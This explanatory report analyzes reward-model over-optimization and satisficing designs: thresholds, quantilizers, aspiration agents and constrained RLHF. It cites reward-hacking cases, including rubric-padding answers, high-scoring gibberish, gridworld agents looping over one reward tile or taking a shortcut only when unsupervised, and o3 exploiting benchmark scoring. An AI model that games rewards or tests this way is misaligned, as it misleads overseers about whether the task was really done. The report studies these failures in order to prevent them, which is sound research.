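A reward model can make errors at the top by misjudging the best outputs or by giving top scores to bad ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that over-optimization comes mainly from such errors, but their theory is about the first kind. They treat the proxy reward as a function of the true reward, with both spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a KL penalty of strength λ, an output at proxy quantile u has a weight proportional to e^(u/λ). With λ = 0.1, the weight at the top is about 150 times that at the median and 22,000 times that at the bottom, so errors at the top matter most.

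In their main example, the proxy ranks the best fraction c of outputs in reverse order and ranks the rest correctly. They describe the result as a collapse at high KL divergence, but the average true reward falls only to 1 − c by their formula. With c = 10%, a maximizer still picks an output better than 90% of what π produces. The reward model misranks excellent and very good answers, but this error involves no exploit.

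If the threshold is at or below the 90th percentile, this kind of error does no harm. The reversal changes only the order of outputs above the threshold, which the rule ignores, so the result is the same as with a flawless reward model. At exactly the 90th percentile, the average true reward is 0.95, compared with 0.90 for maximizing and about 0.925 for the best KL penalty. Errors can do harm under this rule only when they put bad outputs above the threshold.

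The experiments scored answers with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. When GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics from the prompt alone, the scores agreed with the judge's preference in 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. The second figure is below 50% partly because the researchers counted ties as errors, and two good answers can easily meet the same criteria. Strong answers may also be closer in quality and so harder to rank. These results show that the scores carry little information among good answers, which is an argument for ignoring small differences there, but they don't show that bad answers get high scores.

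More worryingly, the quality of models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly. Adding criteria that separated pairs of very good answers delayed the decline. In the health domain, it also raised the win rate against a stronger model, as scored by the judge, from 21.7% to 34.4%. But accuracy on strong answers can't fully explain these results, because the rubrics with the best training results were slightly less accurate on strong answers than those with the second-best results (47.9% compared with 49.2%), and slightly more accurate on weak answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that true quality on tasks outside the training distribution rises and then falls when models optimize rubric scores.

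*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric criteria for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewarded answers for including something, while 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding something. After training, models met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. A bad answer can therefore reach a high threshold by adding material that looks relevant, because it loses few points for its mistakes.

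*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by altering a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Answers earned a substantial reward for naming a specific item without analyzing it. Adding a recommendation for an unwarranted, high-risk test left the score unchanged because no criterion forbade it. Raising the threshold may favor answers with such recommendations if longer lists of recommendations meet more criteria.

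On balance, the evidence suggests that high scores become less informative and that strong optimization finds bad outputs among them. The evidence is better for weak reward models and rubrics than for strong reward models. Results also vary too much between models for one threshold quantile to suit them all.

### The same threshold on easy and hard prompts

The best threshold also depends on the prompt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies systems that draw several answers and check each with a verifier that accepts or rejects it, which is a threshold with only two possible scores. Let p be the probability that an answer from π is correct, a the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the system returns the first accepted answer, the exploit share is

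(1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are correct, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. That share rises to 33% if a tenth of the model's answers are correct, and to 85% if one in a hundred is. The verifier's error rates are the same in all three cases, but exploits make up most of the accepted answers on hard prompts because the model gives so few correct ones.

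Raising the threshold lowers both a and b, so it reduces the exploit share only if b falls by a larger proportion than a does. Drawing more answers makes the system more likely to find one that the verifier accepts, but doesn't reduce the exploit share.

Limiting the number of draws reduces the harm. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that with N draws, the success rate falls short of that of a verifier that accepts no wrong answers by at most N times the average b. If b averages 0.1%, ten draws lower the success rate by at most one percentage point. On a hard prompt, a system with a fixed minimum score and few draws will usually find no acceptable answer and can report that it has none. A quantilizer that accepts the top 10% can't do this, and if only one answer in a hundred is correct, at least 90% of what it returns will be wrong.

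## A minimum score, a target band, and thresholds that move

An instruction to score at least 10 also permits a score of 40. An agent that always finds the highest-scoring answer, even if that answer exploits the reward model, follows this instruction whenever a score of 10 is possible. The threshold rules described so far avoid maximizing only because they add a second instruction, to choose at random among the acceptable outputs. Developers who can't enforce that random choice might prefer a goal that excludes very high scores.

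### Aiming for an amount

The research project SatisfIA studies AI agents with goals of this kind. Developers give the agent an aspiration, a constraint on some measured quantity. More of that quantity isn't necessarily better. For a spacecraft, the aspiration might be an expected position one week from now, with a standard deviation of at most 100 km.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics for an agent that has to make the expected total of a quantity over a whole task fall within a given set. With one quantity, the set is an interval, which can be as narrow as a single value. With several quantities, it can include trade-offs, such as buying ten pieces of fruit in any mix of apples and oranges for at most €1 each.

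The agent needs a model of its environment that gives the probability of every result of every action. Before acting, it works backward from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action. It can then meet any target between those limits.

Suppose an agent has to buy 10 oranges on average. Half the time, the market is well stocked and the agent can buy anywhere from 0 to 30. Otherwise it can buy at most 10. Going to the market therefore allows any expected total from 0 to 20, and the target of 10 is halfway along that range. So the agent aims halfway along the range it finds on arrival, buying 15 oranges at a well-stocked market and 5 at a poorly stocked one, for an average of 10.

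In general, suppose an action's expected total can range from Q₁ to Q₂, and let e be the target. The target's relative position in that range is λ = (e − Q₁)/(Q₂ − Q₁). If the next state allows totals from V₁ to V₂, the new target is (1 − λ)V₁ + λV₂. Over the possible next states, V₁ and V₂ average Q₁ and Q₂ once whatever the step adds is included. The new targets, with the same addition, therefore average exactly e, and the agent can repeat the calculation until the task ends.

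Some actions can't meet the target by themselves. Suppose the agent would rather go to a wholesaler who sells only 12 to 16 oranges at a time. It would aim for 12 there, but sometimes go instead to a neighbor who can spare up to 4. Going to the wholesaler 75% of the time and getting 4 from the neighbor the other 25% gives an average of 10. The method makes the preferred action as likely as the target allows.

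If the aspiration is an interval, the agent moves its midpoint in the same way and shrinks the interval if it no longer fits. This can turn a minimum into a band. Suppose the goal is at least 12 oranges and the highest possible expected total is 20. The interval runs from 12 to 20, and its midpoint, 16, is 80% of the way along the market's range. At a well-stocked market, the new midpoint is 24 and the new interval runs from 20 to 28, which excludes the maximum of 30. Dima and colleagues point out that an agent that starts as a satisficer can therefore avoid maximizing more often than an ordinary satisficer would. But at a poorly stocked market, the new interval runs from 6 to 10, which includes the maximum of 10.

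Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total will fall within the set if the agent's model of the environment is correct and the aspiration is feasible. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states where the agent can never return to a state it has left. The guarantee applies only to the measured quantity, so if that quantity is a learned reward, the agent will achieve the right average proxy reward, but its true reward could be anything.

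### Using the remaining freedom

Many policies usually have the same expected total, so the agent can still choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom to make the agent safer. It could prefer actions that keep the variance of the total low, or keep its policy close in KL divergence to a default policy learned from people doing similar tasks.

A third criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. For a state s, it is

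H(s) = log Σₐ exp(H(s, a)),

where H(s, a) is the greatest unpredictability still possible after action a. If every action has a certain result and leads to a different future, this is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. An agent with two rounds of ten choices ahead of it has a disordering potential of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Preferring states with a low value should keep the agent away from positions in which a fault could do a lot of damage.

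These criteria are measures too, so pushing them to their limits could also have unintended results. Dima and colleagues therefore advise against simply minimizing them. They suggest combining the criteria into a weighted penalty g and choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(−βg), which favors low penalties but keeps some randomness. They add that choosing randomly among adequate actions may itself improve safety, as it does for quantilizers.

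For an agent that writes text, staying close to a default policy is probably the most useful of the three criteria, because it restores the protection provided by the reference distribution. Disordering potential would help little, because the agent can continue in about as many ways after a line of gibberish as after a sensible sentence.

These designs are also very different from current language models. SatisfIA assumes that programmers write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the model of the world, which rules out using one large neural network for both. The project began with reinforcement learning but switched to planning because of problems with the learning algorithms. Dima and colleagues report only preliminary results suggesting that agents could learn the necessary quantities by trial and error when there is a single variable to control.

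### A good average from bad outputs

A system can meet a target for its average score without producing a single good output. The gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues produced averaged 43.8 points, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and −3.4 for random strings. A system that produced this gibberish 44% of the time and random strings 56% of the time would average about 17.5, and so would meet a target set at GPT-5's average.

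A target and a minimum can even lead to the same behavior. Suppose developers require an average proxy reward of at least τ and choose the policy that meets this requirement with the smallest KL divergence from the reference distribution π. If π's average is below τ, the chosen policy has an average of exactly τ, because a higher average would require moving further from π. A target of τ would give the same policy, which, as explained earlier, favors the highest-scoring exploits.

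Limiting the variance helps by restricting how often outputs can score far above the mean. If scores have a standard deviation of σ, the probability of scoring at least k points above the mean is at most σ²/(σ² + k²), by a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. The mixture of gibberish and random strings has a standard deviation of about 23. If developers required a mean of 17.5 and a standard deviation of at most 3, no more than about 1.3% of outputs could score 43.8 or higher. This would not affect exploits that score close to 17.5.

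Developers can also state a limit on individual outputs as an expectation. Dima and colleagues describe quantities that equal 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected value of each is the probability of that event. The aspiration could then be that at least 95% of outputs score between 15 and 20. The agent can't meet this goal by averaging very high scores with very low ones.

### A band on each score

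A band accepts an output if its proxy reward lies between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit excludes extremely high scores because they can be evidence that the reward model has made an error.

In the earlier example, true reward equals the quantile up to 0.95, and the top 5% of outputs are worthless exploits. The best minimum was at quantile 0.69. A well-placed band does much better, but a badly placed one can do much worse. In each case, the system samples from the part of π within the limits.

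| Accepted quantiles | Exploit share | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 to 1.00 (best minimum) | 16% | 0.69 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 0% | 0.875 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0% | 0.925 |
| 0.90 to 0.97 | 29% | 0.66 |
| 0.93 to 0.98 | 60% | 0.38 |

The earlier proof that the best threshold is at least as good as best-of-n or a KL penalty applies only to rules that never make a higher-scoring output less likely, relative to π, than a lower-scoring one, so it doesn't cover bands. A band can exclude the exploits at the top, so it doesn't have to dilute them with mediocre answers.

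The band's advantage depends on knowing where the exploits begin. Setting the upper limit two percentage points too high, at 0.97, makes the band slightly worse than the best minimum. Setting the whole band five points too low reduces the average true reward by only 0.05, so designers should again err on the low side. An unnecessary upper limit also does little harm. If there were no exploits, accepting quantiles 0.90 to 0.95 would give an average true reward of 0.925, compared with 0.95 for accepting everything above 0.90. With the exploits, removing the upper limit would reduce the average to 0.46.

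A band is more dangerous than a minimum if the exploits lie inside it. If they lie between the 70th and 75th percentiles, a minimum at the 70th percentile gives an exploit share of 17%. A band from the 70th to the 80th gives 50%, because it excludes the sound answers above the 80th. The quantilizer guarantee weakens for the same reason. Accepting 5% of π can make an exploit up to 20 times as likely as before selection, while the best minimum in the table can make it only about 3 times as likely.

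Strong optimization can also find exploits that score within the band. When Zhang and colleagues' exploits in one set were shortened, the average score fell below GPT-5's, so some of them probably scored about as well as a good answer. A band would reject gibberish that scores 43.8, but if training rewards every output in the band, it could find gibberish that scores 17.5 instead. The upper limit is more useful when a system samples from π, where exploits with very high scores appear by accident.

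### Selten's aspiration adaptation theory

Designers often don't know in advance what score is achievable, and one answer is to let the threshold move. Aspiration adaptation theory describes how people do this. The economist Reinhard Selten developed it with Heinz Sauermann in 1962, then developed a more general form in 1998. The theory assumes that people have several goals and don't combine them into one scale. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, explain that the problem may be too complex for a combined scale, or the person may lack the resources to work one out.

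*Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) illustrates the theory with a firm that has goals for profit and market share. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the firm plans in steps of $1 million of profit and five percentage points of market share, and currently aims for $3 million and 20%. It also has an urgency order, which determines which goal to raise first. If profit is more urgent, the managers ask their departments whether $4 million is feasible with a 20% share. If it is, they adopt that aspiration and ask about $5 million.

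When a step isn't feasible, the managers try the next most urgent goal. If $6 million is out of reach but the firm could combine $5 million with a 25% share, it adopts that aspiration and tries again. It stops when it can't raise either goal by one step without lowering the other, and then carries out the plan. If the first aspiration isn't feasible, the firm lowers one goal at a time until it finds a feasible combination, and may then be able to move up again.

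The managers never decide how much profit they would give up for a larger market share, so two firms with the same opportunities can end up with different combinations of profit and market share, depending on where they started and which goal they considered more urgent. Developers could apply the same procedure to thresholds on several reward models.

Selten and colleagues tested the theory in an experiment where participants ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. The participants knew which variables affected which, but not by how much. They chose their own goals, and the software accurately showed whether each aspiration was feasible. In 92% of periods, they ended up with more than one goal. They mostly behaved as the theory predicts, raising exactly one goal when an improvement was feasible and lowering exactly one when the current aspiration was infeasible.

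In another experiment, participants ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Some had to set goals, including the default rates they wanted to be able to survive, while others only chose investments. As quiet periods passed, those who only chose investments took more and more risk, while those who set goals remained steadier. Selten's explanation is that people can't learn from quiet periods how bad a crisis would be, and that setting a goal for default rates made them notice this. Developers make a similar mistake when they raise a threshold because they have not yet seen any exploits, since finding none among outputs that score 10 is little evidence that outputs scoring 20 have none.

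With a single goal, the theory is also close to maximizing, because the procedure stops only when the next step up is not feasible and so ends within one step of the maximum. For a learned reward, a score is feasible if any output reaches it, even one that exploits the reward model. The monopoly software gave participants correct answers about what was feasible, but a reward model may not.

### When success raises the threshold

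In the earlier example where the reward model wrongly added 100 points to one output in 1,000, the best threshold was 2.44. Suppose developers start with a threshold of 1 and raise it by 0.1 whenever the system finds an acceptable output. The system then satisfices at each step but maximizes in the long run. The threshold passes 2.44 after 15 successes. After 30 it reaches 4, where 97% of accepted outputs are errors, and it can keep rising past 100.

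One warning sign is how long the search takes:

| Threshold | Average draws needed | Average draws if the reward model had no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 42 | 44 |
| 3 | 426 | 741 |
| 4 | 969 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.5 million |

Better answers should be harder to find, so the search should take longer each time developers raise the threshold. If it stops taking longer, the system has probably started to rely on errors in the reward model.

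Letting the threshold fall after failures doesn't reliably solve this problem. Suppose the system makes up to 100 draws for each task, raises the threshold by 0.1 if it finds an acceptable output, and lowers it by 0.1 if it doesn't. The threshold settles around 2.5, where success and failure are equally likely. The exploit share there is 14%, and the average true reward is 2.43, almost as high as at the best threshold.

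With 1,000 draws per task, the system succeeds 63% of the time through outputs with the 100-point error alone, even when no sound answer meets the threshold. The threshold therefore keeps rising until it settles at about 99.5, where every accepted output is an error and the average true reward is 0.51. The shift to accepting only errors happens at about 690 draws per task, because the system then has enough computing power to find errors regularly under the same rule for moving the threshold.

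A threshold that only falls can't escalate like this, and lowering it makes any exploits at the top of the scale a smaller share of the accepted outputs. But it eventually accepts something for every prompt, whereas a system with a fixed minimum can report that it found no acceptable answer.

Dima and colleagues also let aspirations move, but to preserve an expected total. Their orange buyer keeps that total at 10 by raising its target to 15 when the market is well stocked and lowering it to 5 when it isn't. SatisfIA explicitly distinguishes this from adjusting aspirations to maximize reward over time.

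### When satisficing finds the best option

Moving toward the maximum is an advantage if the reward is accurate. *Case Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) studies agents that judge each option by how well it worked in the past and use the aspiration level as a default value. If that level is too low, an agent may stay with the first option that exceeds it and never discover a better one. If it is too high, even the best option falls short of it, and the agent keeps switching. Adjusting the level based on experience can correct both problems and bring the agent closer to optimal behavior.

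Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2009), in *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic*, propose a formal model of satisficing that represents aspirations explicitly. They find that satisficing can lead to optimal behavior in the long run in one class of problems, but leads to sensible, suboptimal behavior in all others. For certain bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, the model also predicts how often the agent will choose each option.

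A simple agent with a fixed threshold shows how both outcomes can arise. It has two options, stays with its current one after a satisfactory result, and switches after an unsatisfactory one. Let the options be satisfactory with probabilities p₁ and p₂. In the long run, the agent chooses the first option a fraction

(1 − p₂)/((1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂))

of the time. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.6, this is 80%. The agent gets a satisfactory result 84% of the time, which is better than the 75% it would get by choosing at random but worse than the 90% it would get from the first option alone. If the first option were always satisfactory, the agent would eventually settle on it and never leave.

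With a proxy reward, the option that always reaches the threshold may be an exploit. Suppose an honest method reaches the threshold 90% of the time, while an exploit always does. The agent will try the honest method about ten times on average before its first failure, then switch to the exploit permanently, because it keeps any option that hasn't failed. This same behavior is what makes satisficing optimal when the reward is accurate.

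More elaborate learning methods have the same problem if they use the same reward. To measure how well an agent satisfices, *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2025) adds up how far the average rewards of the agent's chosen options fall short of the threshold. An agent that always chose the exploit would have a total shortfall of zero on the proxy reward.

### Does satisficing's success under uncertainty carry over?

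Artinger and colleagues argue that satisficing is often a good strategy, not just a compromise. They conclude that it is usually inferior to optimizing under risk, where people know all the options, possible outcomes and probabilities, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where nobody can list everything that might happen.

Even under risk, a threshold can be optimal when searching is costly. Rosenfeld and Kraus describe a shopper looking for a television. Prices are normally distributed with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 200, and each store visit costs 15. The best strategy is to stop at the first price of 789 or less, because at 789 the expected saving from one more visit equals the cost of the visit. But finding that number requires knowing the distribution of prices.

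Much of the evidence that simple rules work under uncertainty comes from prediction tasks. Artinger and colleagues report a comparison on 20 datasets, with subjects ranging from school dropout rates to property prices. A rule that used only the first informative attribute fitted known cases less well than multiple regression but predicted new cases better. In another study, a rule that counted the good and bad attributes of early-stage business ventures and compared the totals with set levels classified 83% of the ventures correctly, compared with 79% for a linear model. Simple rules have fewer quantities to estimate from limited data, so they are less likely to fit noise.

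Part of this argument applies to reward models. When differences between high scores are mostly noise, ignoring them loses little. Designers of reward models also face uncertainty in Artinger and colleagues' sense, because they can't list every way of exploiting the model.

However, the datasets in these studies were fixed, and nobody altered a property's features to improve its prediction. A system that searches for high-scoring outputs tends to select cases where the reward model is wrong. A rule that handles random noise well may still do badly with errors selected this way.

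The evidence on moving thresholds also comes from people with more reliable feedback. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car sales in which nearly all dealers set a high price at first and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. In densely populated areas, where they could learn sooner that a price was too high, they waited less before lowering it. A sale brings in money, so the dealers were adjusting to the outcome they cared about. A threshold that responds to the proxy reward isn't tied to true reward in this way unless people, or a more reliable model, regularly grade the outputs it accepts.

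Artinger and colleagues recommend judging strategies under uncertainty by comparing their performance on new cases. For a threshold on a learned reward, those cases should include outputs found with the same search and number of draws that the system will use in practice. In the example with 100-point errors, a test with 100 draws per task would have made the moving threshold look almost ideal.

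## What training does when every acceptable output earns the same reward

The threshold rules described so far select from a fixed distribution π and leave the model unchanged. Developers more often train the model on the reward so that it produces acceptable outputs directly. The threshold then determines which outputs earn reward, but not how often the trained model produces each one.

### One objective, many optima

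If an output earns a reward of 1 when its proxy reward reaches τ and 0 otherwise, a trained model that produces output y with probability P(y) has an average reward of P(A), the probability that its output is acceptable. Any model that produces only acceptable outputs earns the maximum average of 1, whether it follows the uniform rule, follows the reference-weighted rule, or gives the same exploit every time.

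Developers who want a particular one of these distributions have to add a term that favors it. For the uniform rule, that term is an entropy bonus. If training maximizes P(A) + αH(P), where H is the entropy of whole outputs, the best P makes each acceptable output e^(1/α) times as likely as each unacceptable one. As α approaches zero, P approaches the uniform rule.

With text, α has to be tiny for acceptable outputs to get most of the probability. In the earlier string example, about one string in 10^300 reached the threshold, so e^(1/α) has to exceed 10^300, which requires an α below about 0.0014. Lowering α past that point shifts most of the optimum's probability from nonsense that fails the threshold to nonsense that passes it.

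For the reference-weighted rule, the extra term is a KL penalty. Let training maximize P(A) − λ × KL(P‖π). Setting the derivative with respect to P(y) to zero, as in the earlier derivation of the Boltzmann distribution, gives

P(y) ∝ π(y)e^(1/λ) for acceptable outputs, and P(y) ∝ π(y) for all others.

The penalty therefore multiplies the odds of an acceptable output by e^(1/λ). If q is again the probability that a draw from π is acceptable, then P(A) = qe^(1/λ)/(qe^(1/λ) + 1 − q). The table shows the result when 1% of π's outputs are acceptable.

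| Penalty strength λ | Factor e^(1/λ) | Acceptable outputs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

For every λ, the acceptable outputs keep the same proportions relative to each other as under π. Weakening the penalty moves the model closer to the reference-weighted rule but never past it, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under π. But with an ordinary score, each reduction in λ shifts more probability toward the highest-scoring exploits.

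*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains language models with a KL penalty of weight λ, gives failures a reward of −1 and successes a reward of 0. It describes the factor e^(r/λ) as a soft constraint when λ is small, because the factor is then close to 0 for failures and 1 for successes. It also shows that the objective equals a constant minus λ times the KL divergence of the model from the optimal policy.

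The identity implies that a small λ also weakens the pull toward the reference-weighted rule's proportions. In Gans's three-output example with a threshold of 0.6, that rule produces the exploit 4% of the time. A model that always produces the exploit has a divergence of log 25.5, or about 3.2 nats, from the rule. With λ = 0.01, this model's objective is 0.96, only 0.03 below the optimum of 0.99, so a training run could easily end with such a model.

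Developers can also keep the differences between scores but limit their effect. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) train on an output's quantile among the outputs of the original model π, with a KL penalty of weight λ. Without ties, quantiles are spread evenly under π, and the constant that makes the optimal probabilities add up to 1 is λ(e^(1/λ) − 1). Knowing this constant lets them fit the optimal policy by regression, even on outputs collected earlier. The constant also implies that, for small λ, no output becomes more than about 1/λ times as likely as under π. With λ = 0.01, the cap is about 100, the same as for a quantilizer that accepts the top 1%. Unlike the quantilizer, this method still gives higher scores more weight, and about 63% of the trained model's outputs would come from that top 1%.

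None of these terms helps if π itself favors a bad way of passing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that a KL constraint would struggle to stop an agent from getting nearly the maximum reward. Its experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the reference. Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviors, and the trained agent exploited this. The paper calls the results bad but not catastrophic. A flat reward would remove the incentive to exceed the threshold, but a simple behavior that passes would remain, because the reference-weighted rule preserves its share of the acceptable outputs.

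### Which acceptable output training finds

Without an entropy or KL term, the result depends on the training algorithm and on luck. A small calculation shows how much the algorithm matters. Give the model one adjustable number per output, turn these numbers into probabilities with the usual softmax formula, and let training follow the exact gradient of P(A). For two acceptable outputs y₁ and y₂, the logarithm of P(y₁)/P(y₂) then changes at the rate

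(P(y₁) − P(y₂))(1 − P(A)).

The more common output keeps growing relative to the rarer one until every output is acceptable. In Gans's example, the exploit starts at 2% and the good output at 49%. By the time 99% of outputs are acceptable, the exploit has fallen to about 0.4%, a tenth of its share under the reference-weighted rule. If the starting shares are swapped, the exploit ends at 98.6%.

A variant called the natural gradient adjusts each step for the way the probabilities depend on the model's parameters. In the same setting, it multiplies the probability of every acceptable output by the same factor, so it ends at exactly the reference-weighted rule without a KL penalty. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* says that reinforcement learning in practice uses samples from the model itself, which biases it toward solutions with a low KL divergence from the starting model even when the objective has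 no such penalty. The reference-weighted rule has the lowest divergence of all policies that produce only acceptable outputs, so ordinary training may end up nearer to it than the many-optima argument would lead one to expect.

But a real training run draws a limited number of samples, and the acceptable outputs it happens to draw first are reinforced first, which makes them more likely to be drawn again. Suppose that 4% of acceptable draws are exploits, and take the extreme case in which each run settles permanently on the first acceptable output it finds. About one trained model in 25 would then exploit the reward every time, and the other 24 never would. The average over many runs would still match the reference-weighted rule, but a developer who trains one model would get one that exploits either always or never. A model that always exploits is at least easier to catch in testing than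 one that does so 4% of the time.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides experimental evidence of this kind of lock-in. Çağatan and Zhao turned simple gridworlds into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to act in them. One gridworld is a boat race in which the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The agent is meant to complete laps, but stepping back and forth over a single arrow also earns reward. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models settled on stepping back and forth. Their observed reward was about 22, while their hidden reward, which measures progress around the track, was close to zero.

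A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task. It had a hidden reward of 48 but an observed reward of only 24. Completing laps therefore earns nearly the same observed reward as the behavior the smaller models learned, which makes the boat race close to a flat objective. Training settled on the behavior that the smaller models found first. According to Çağatan and Zhao, those models never sampled the lap-completing policy. A model that started out completing laps might well have kept doing so under the same reward.

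Several attempts to fix this failed. In another of the gridworlds, where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe policy but didn't prevent it, and showing the model more of its own history didn't help. Neither did giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits in place, and raising it to 0.1 made the models incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that a bonus on individual tokens produces small variations in wording, whereas escaping the exploit requires taking a different course of action for many steps. The 14-billion-parameter runs stopped before fully converging, so longer training might have changed their results.

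### Capping the reward smoothly

A reward of 0 or 1 also creates a practical problem. If none of a model's samples reaches the threshold, they all earn 0 and training has nothing to learn from. Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* suggests a reward that still rises below the threshold but levels off above it. In this report's notation, it replaces the proxy reward r with

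log σ((r − τ)/w),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and w sets how gradual the transition is. Well below τ, this is close to (r − τ)/w, so higher scores still earn more. Well above τ, it is close to zero whatever the score.

With a KL penalty of strength 1, the optimum gives each output a probability proportional to π(y)σ((r − τ)/w). As w shrinks, this approaches the reference-weighted rule. If τ is far above any score the model can reach, the result is the same as ordinary training with a KL penalty. Kolb suggests starting with a large w and reducing it during training.

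In the earlier comparison with GPT-5's answers, which averaged 17.5 points, training with an ordinary KL penalty multiplied the odds of the gibberish by about 260 billion. With the capped reward, at τ = 17.5 and w = 1, training doubles them. It also cuts the odds of an answer scoring 12.5, relative to one scoring 17.5, by a factor of about 75, so it still strongly favors answers that reach the threshold.

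The method is harder to apply to an agent that takes many steps, because the cap applies to the total reward and the agent has to keep track of what it has already earned. Chance is also a difficulty, because Kolb's method conditions on having reached the threshold. An agent that does this naively treats good luck as something it can choose, so it may take or avoid gambles for the wrong reasons. Kolb describes a partial correction from soft Q-learning, an existing algorithm, and says that further adjustments would be ideal.

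Kolb and four others carried out the project between January and April 2025 at AI Safety Camp, a program for volunteer research teams. Their practical versions of quantilization did better than KL-penalized training in two setups, one with an agent that takes many steps and one with a language model. The camp's summary gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The team also found it hard to identify tasks with a suitable reference policy and settled on one task for each setup, which leaves open how often the method would be usable.

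### Holding the average reward at a target

Constrained training instead steers the model toward a chosen average reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to produce the next line of an everyday conversation. One of their two proxy rewards measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking. They used an average of several other measures of text quality and diversity as the true reward.

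Training on either proxy alone first raised the true reward, then lowered it. The paper calls the proxy reward at the peak a "proxy point". Because the two proxies are correlated, the best pair of targets for using them together differed from the proxy points found separately. Finding that pair took several training runs with regular checks of the true reward, though the paper also introduces a search method that needs only one run.

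Their method adjusts the weight on each proxy reward during training. In the version with exact targets, the weight rises while the average is below the target and falls while it is above, and the rest of the objective keeps the model close to π. The version with minimum targets stops optimizing for a proxy once its average is high enough, but that average can still rise as the model improves on the other proxy. Moskovitz and colleagues report that their methods improved the final evaluation scores, but their true reward was itself a set of automatic measures, and they tested only one small model on one task.

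All these targets apply to averages, so a mixture of exploits and poor answers can meet them. Constrained training limits how far the average rises, but it doesn't give every acceptable output the same reward.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, against proxy reward models of three sizes and measured the true reward with a larger gold model. Constrained training kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing. Many policies have the same average proxy reward, so training can drift from one to another without changing that average. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not show when over-optimization has begun.

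They also measured one likely cause of the drift. During reinforcement learning, the models produced more and more answers containing tokens that were very unlikely given the reward model's training data. The proxy correctly predicted whether the gold model would prefer an answer to the original model's in 76% of cases when the answer had no such tokens, and in 58% when it did.

Constrained training was also unstable in these experiments, and its theoretical guarantees are limited. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that methods with adjustable weights guarantee their limits only on average, and that averaging the parameters of a large model's successive policies isn't possible. The paper instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost of the model's outputs exceeds a limit. Policies within the limit incur no penalty, so a separate reward determines which of them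 training favors.

### Pass/fail tests

By far the most common threshold reward in current training is a pass-fail test. Developers use these tests to train reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Such a test is usually not a learned reward model. Its errors come from cases its writers left out or got wrong, and a developer who finds an error can often fix it directly. But every passing solution earns the same reward, so the argument about many optima still applies.

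A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Çağatan and Zhao used, samples several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction p of the attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an adjusted reward of

√((1 − p)/p).

This is 1 when half of the attempts pass and about 3.9 when one in 16 passes. When all of them pass, the differences are zero and the task has no further effect on the model. The method therefore gives the largest boost to a rare success on a hard task, where honest solutions are scarcest and an exploit is most likely to be the first success. Once every attempt passes by using the exploit, the test reward does not push the model toward an honest solution.

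Finished models do sometimes pass without doing the task, but the rates vary widely. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually exploited the scoring in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function may have made it easier for o3 to bypass and drawn its attention to that possibility. Another possible explanation is that the RE-Bench tasks were harder.

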